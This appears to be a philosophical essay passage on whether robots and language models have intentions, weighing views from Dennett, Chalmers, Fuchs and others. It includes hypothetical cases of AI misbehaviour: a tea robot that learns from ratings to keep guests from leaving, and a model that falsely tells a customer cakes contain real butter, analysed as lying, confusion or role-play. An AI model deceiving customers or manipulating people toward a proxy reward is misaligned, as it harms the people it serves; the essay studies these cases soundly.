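In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby argue that some machines are more than tools but less than full agents. They first reject a demanding view of intention that they attribute to the philosopher Donald Davidson. On that view, someone who intends to pour coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids can be poured, and much else, so a being has either a whole network of beliefs or none. Strasser and Wilby object that infants and some animals seem to act together with others without such a network, and that if Davidson were right, it would be hard to explain how children gradually become full agents.

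They also reject Searle's claim that mental states are as biological as digestion, because the way living beings are agents may be only one of several. They conclude that some machines have minimal agency, and recommend an "AI-stance" toward a machine we are doing something with. We should treat it as fully rational in choosing means but as having nothing to contribute about ends. A tea robot may find the best way around the furniture, but it can't judge whether serving tea is worthwhile. We shouldn't expect a machine to act rationally at all outside the tasks its makers designed it for. Strasser and Wilby think this stance also avoids suggesting that we can blame a machine as we would a person.

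The argument that machines lack intentions rests partly on Stuart Russell's remark that a machine's objective comes from outside, for instance as a goal or a reward. But a waiter also gets his orders from outside, and he still intends to bring the omelette. If he differs from a machine, it is because he can refuse or decide that something else matters more. A language model can also turn down a request and compare the merits of two plans, though its training affects how it does so. Its developers may be responsible for all of this, but the waiter example suggests that getting a goal from outside doesn't rule out intending it. Machines are also not fully rational in choosing how to reach a goal, since the same model may plan a journey well and fail a simple puzzle.

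Durt and Noller look for the purposes in people's interactions with the machine. Durt thinks that an evaluator who judges a machine's answers in a Turing test supplies the understanding that people attribute to the machine. He regards talk of a machine's own beliefs and desires as part of the mistaken idea that AI is a subject.

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, argues that AI extends what people do. He compares it with technologies that the philosopher Don Ihde discusses, such as glasses, which change how their wearer sees, and thermometers, which give readings that somebody has to interpret. Noller thinks people are more deeply involved in AI than in either of these. They put their purposes into it through the language and data they provide, and then act on the patterns it finds. On this account, the host intends to refill the guest's cup, and the robot extends what she can do.

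This works well as long as the robot does what the host wants. But suppose that guests who stay longer give the robot better ratings, and it learns to keep refilling their cups when they are trying to leave, which nobody intended. Noller could say that the ratings were a poor measure of people's purposes and that responsible designers would choose a different one. In the meantime, the host still has to predict the robot's behavior, and her predictions will be better if she assumes that it is trying to keep people at the table rather than carrying out her wishes.

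Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, likewise reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. This helps us determine who is responsible for the robot, since its makers and raters all contributed, but it doesn't help the guest work out how to get past the robot to the door.

### Do trained agents and language models have goals?

By the definitions in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a system has a belief if it represents how things stand, and a desire if it represents a situation to bring about or ranks several of them. Many reinforcement-learning robots could meet these definitions. For example, a tea robot might keep a map of the table and assign a higher value to a full cup than to an empty one.

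It may be hard to tell *which* desire such a robot has. If every cup during its training stood upright, the robot may have learned to want full cups, or only to pour tea wherever it detects a cup. Both descriptions fit everything it has done so far, but they predict different behavior once a guest turns his cup over. A robot that has learned the second goal will pour tea over the base. *Grokking the intentional stance* argues more generally that predicting a system in new situations takes additional assumptions about how it works inside, which the intentional stance alone can't provide.

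In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Their main example for representation is a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong 1.7 percent of the time, or about one square per board.

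Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that such internal states affect what models produce, and conclude that language models represent the world. They are less sure about goals. A model has goals only if its outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of those goals. The way models play games suggests that they may form plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive. If they are right, a model may have something like beliefs without intending anything.

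Others think the question is easier, though they don't agree on the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Cappelen and Dever infer that models have beliefs and desires directly from the fact that models answer questions and make suggestions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words meaning. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, finds it implausible that models want to communicate, but also implausible to deny it, because we can predict them so well by assuming that they do.

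A sentence may be about the world even if whatever produced it intends nothing. When a chatbot writes that the last train leaves at six, its sentence can be false, just as a printed timetable can be. Freire and colleagues discuss Grindrod's proposal to apply Ruth Millikan's theory of language to language models. On this theory, words are about things because using them properly depends on a mapping between words and the world. Grindrod argues that language models exploit such a mapping. Freire and colleagues reply that, even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the models do so intentionally.

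In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers calls these systems quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which makes it possible to discuss them without settling the dispute. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way philosophers like Dennett define a belief, but doesn't claim that this definition captures what a belief is. Congdon gives the example of Claude, which seemed to have a quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

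Chalmers also thinks that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model itself. So if two guests consult the same model, one quasi-agent may plan to book the six o'clock train and the other the seven o'clock. "The model intends to book the six o'clock" would then be ambiguous.

How long such a plan lasts matters. Dennett observes that people who declare a desire acquire an interest in satisfying exactly that desire, if they are true to their word. A chatbot that promises to remind the guest about his train may have nothing that connects the promise with a later reminder. If it records the promise, checks the timetable, and finds another way to reach him when his phone is off, there is much more reason to say that it intends to remind him. On Dennett's account, this could be literally correct. Fuchs would still disagree, but he would have to base his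 objection on what the system is, because it would be doing what a committed person does.

### Which answers depend on a shared lifeworld?

| Answer | Does the robot intend to refill the cup? | Role of a shared lifeworld |
|---|---|---|
| Category mistake | No | We can understand someone's intentions only if we share a form of life |
| Intentional stance | Yes, if this predicts its behavior well enough | None, though the robot needs connections with its surroundings |
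| As if | Not literally | People need enough in common with one another to find the same descriptions useful |
| Make-believe | Only within the game | The players share customs of pretending |
| Minimal agency | It chooses the means, but not the end | People supply the end and the setting |
| Extended human agency | People do, by means of the robot | It supplies the purposes that the robot carries out |

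Fuchs thinks that only conscious beings have intentions, and that we can understand a being's intentions only if we share a form of life with it. A conscious creature with an utterly foreign way of life could therefore have intentions that we couldn't understand, so the lack of a shared lifeworld doesn't by itself rule out intentions.

Dennett's answer also depends more on our own lives in practice than in theory. He tells us to assume that a system believes all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. We then have to decide what its interests are. His starting list for people includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. A host who works from this list will understand most guests fairly well, but she can't use it to work out a robot's interests.

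### Mistakes from putting oneself in the machine's place

If Gordon is right, people by default treat the facts they know as facts for everyone, and correct this only when something goes wrong. A host who simulates a machine this way will also tend to attribute her own purposes to it. She will misinterpret it wherever its background differs from hers, even if she says it has intentions only in an as-if sense.

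In the apocalypse puzzle that Collins and Thorne tried in April 2025, for example, none of the models recommended staying with the first box. Someone who put herself in the models' place would probably have expected at least some of them to do so, because she would have thought of a survivor's need for the goat.

A machine may also respond to a description of its situation differently than a person would. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it can be much harder to say what a language model believes than what a person or an animal believes. Changing the text a model receives easily changes what it seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

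Suppose a tester tells a model that it works for a caterer who has run out of real butter, and that a customer is asking about the cakes. The model tells the customer that the cakes contain real butter. If the tester imagines herself in the model's position, she takes the shortage as a fact, so anyone who denied it would be lying or confused. But the model may have treated the description as the start of a story and written what a dishonest caterer would say.

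Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, before the model answers, lying has a probability of 0.2, confusion 0.3 and role-play 0.5. The model gives the false assurance with probability 0.8 if it is disposed to lie, 0.1 if it is confused and 0.6 if it is playing a role. Multiplying each explanation's two probabilities gives 0.16, 0.03 and 0.30, so the probability of a lie after the false assurance is 0.16 / 0.49, or about 33 percent. A tester who never considers role-play compares only the first two products and gets 0.16 / 0.19, or about 84 percent. She becomes confident that the model intends to deceive people because her background leaves out the most likely explanation.

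She could check by changing the story while keeping the facts the same. If the model is playing the shady caterer, it should become truthful when she describes the caterer as honest. A model with a stable aim of deceiving customers should look for another way to do it. The test isn't conclusive, because a cunning liar might also behave well when the description called for honesty. She would also need to know something about how the model's developers trained it, and perhaps look inside it. The Decoder describes Chalmers's proposal for research of this kind, which would try to identify a system's attitudes toward particular propositions, such as wanting to win.

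By this point, the tester is using a theory of language models. She can still answer some questions by simulation, such as what a robot can see from behind a teapot, but she shouldn't assume that the robot wants what she would want in its position.

### Would the same doubt rule out animals and foreigners?

One might object that foxes and people from distant cultures also have backgrounds different from ours. If a different background were a reason to deny that a machine has intentions, we would also have to deny that foxes and those people have intentions. That would be absurd, and in the case of people it would repeat an old and ugly mistake.

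The objection succeeds against anyone who concludes from our mispredictions that a machine has no intentions. A host who doesn't know a visitor's customs may misread everything the visitor does at the table, but the visitor still has intentions. Dennett even allows that two cultures might ascribe different beliefs to the same person and predict his behavior about equally well. Strasser and Wilby make a similar point against Davidson, using animals and infants to argue that agency doesn't require all the concepts an adult has.

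But the objection doesn't make our predictions about machines any more reliable. The foreign visitor gets thirsty and tired, grew up among people who cared for him, and doesn't want to be laughed at. The host can rely on all this while she learns his customs. She can assume less about a fox, but she knows that it gets hungry and avoids pain. Dennett notes that people design better traps by working out what an animal knows and wants. This is good evidence for ascribing goals to animals, but ascribing subtle motives to them works less well. An owner who thinks her dog chewed a shoe out of spite may be relying too heavily on simulation.

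A chatbot misleads in a different way, because it talks about thirst and embarrassment in the words of people who have felt them. The host may so correct for its background less than she would for a visitor whose manners seem strange from the start. Fuchs can also accept that foreigners and many animals have intentions without giving up his view of machines, since foreigners and animals are alive and, in his broad sense, share a form of life with us. Someone who follows Dennett can't rely on that distinction, and has to compare how well ascribing goals predicts the fox's behavior with how well it predicts the machine's.

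If a host misjudges what a foreign visitor intends, the visitor can correct her, and she has good reason to believe him. A chatbot can correct her too, but she would have to find out whether it was reporting a plan it would later act on or only writing what a guest would say.
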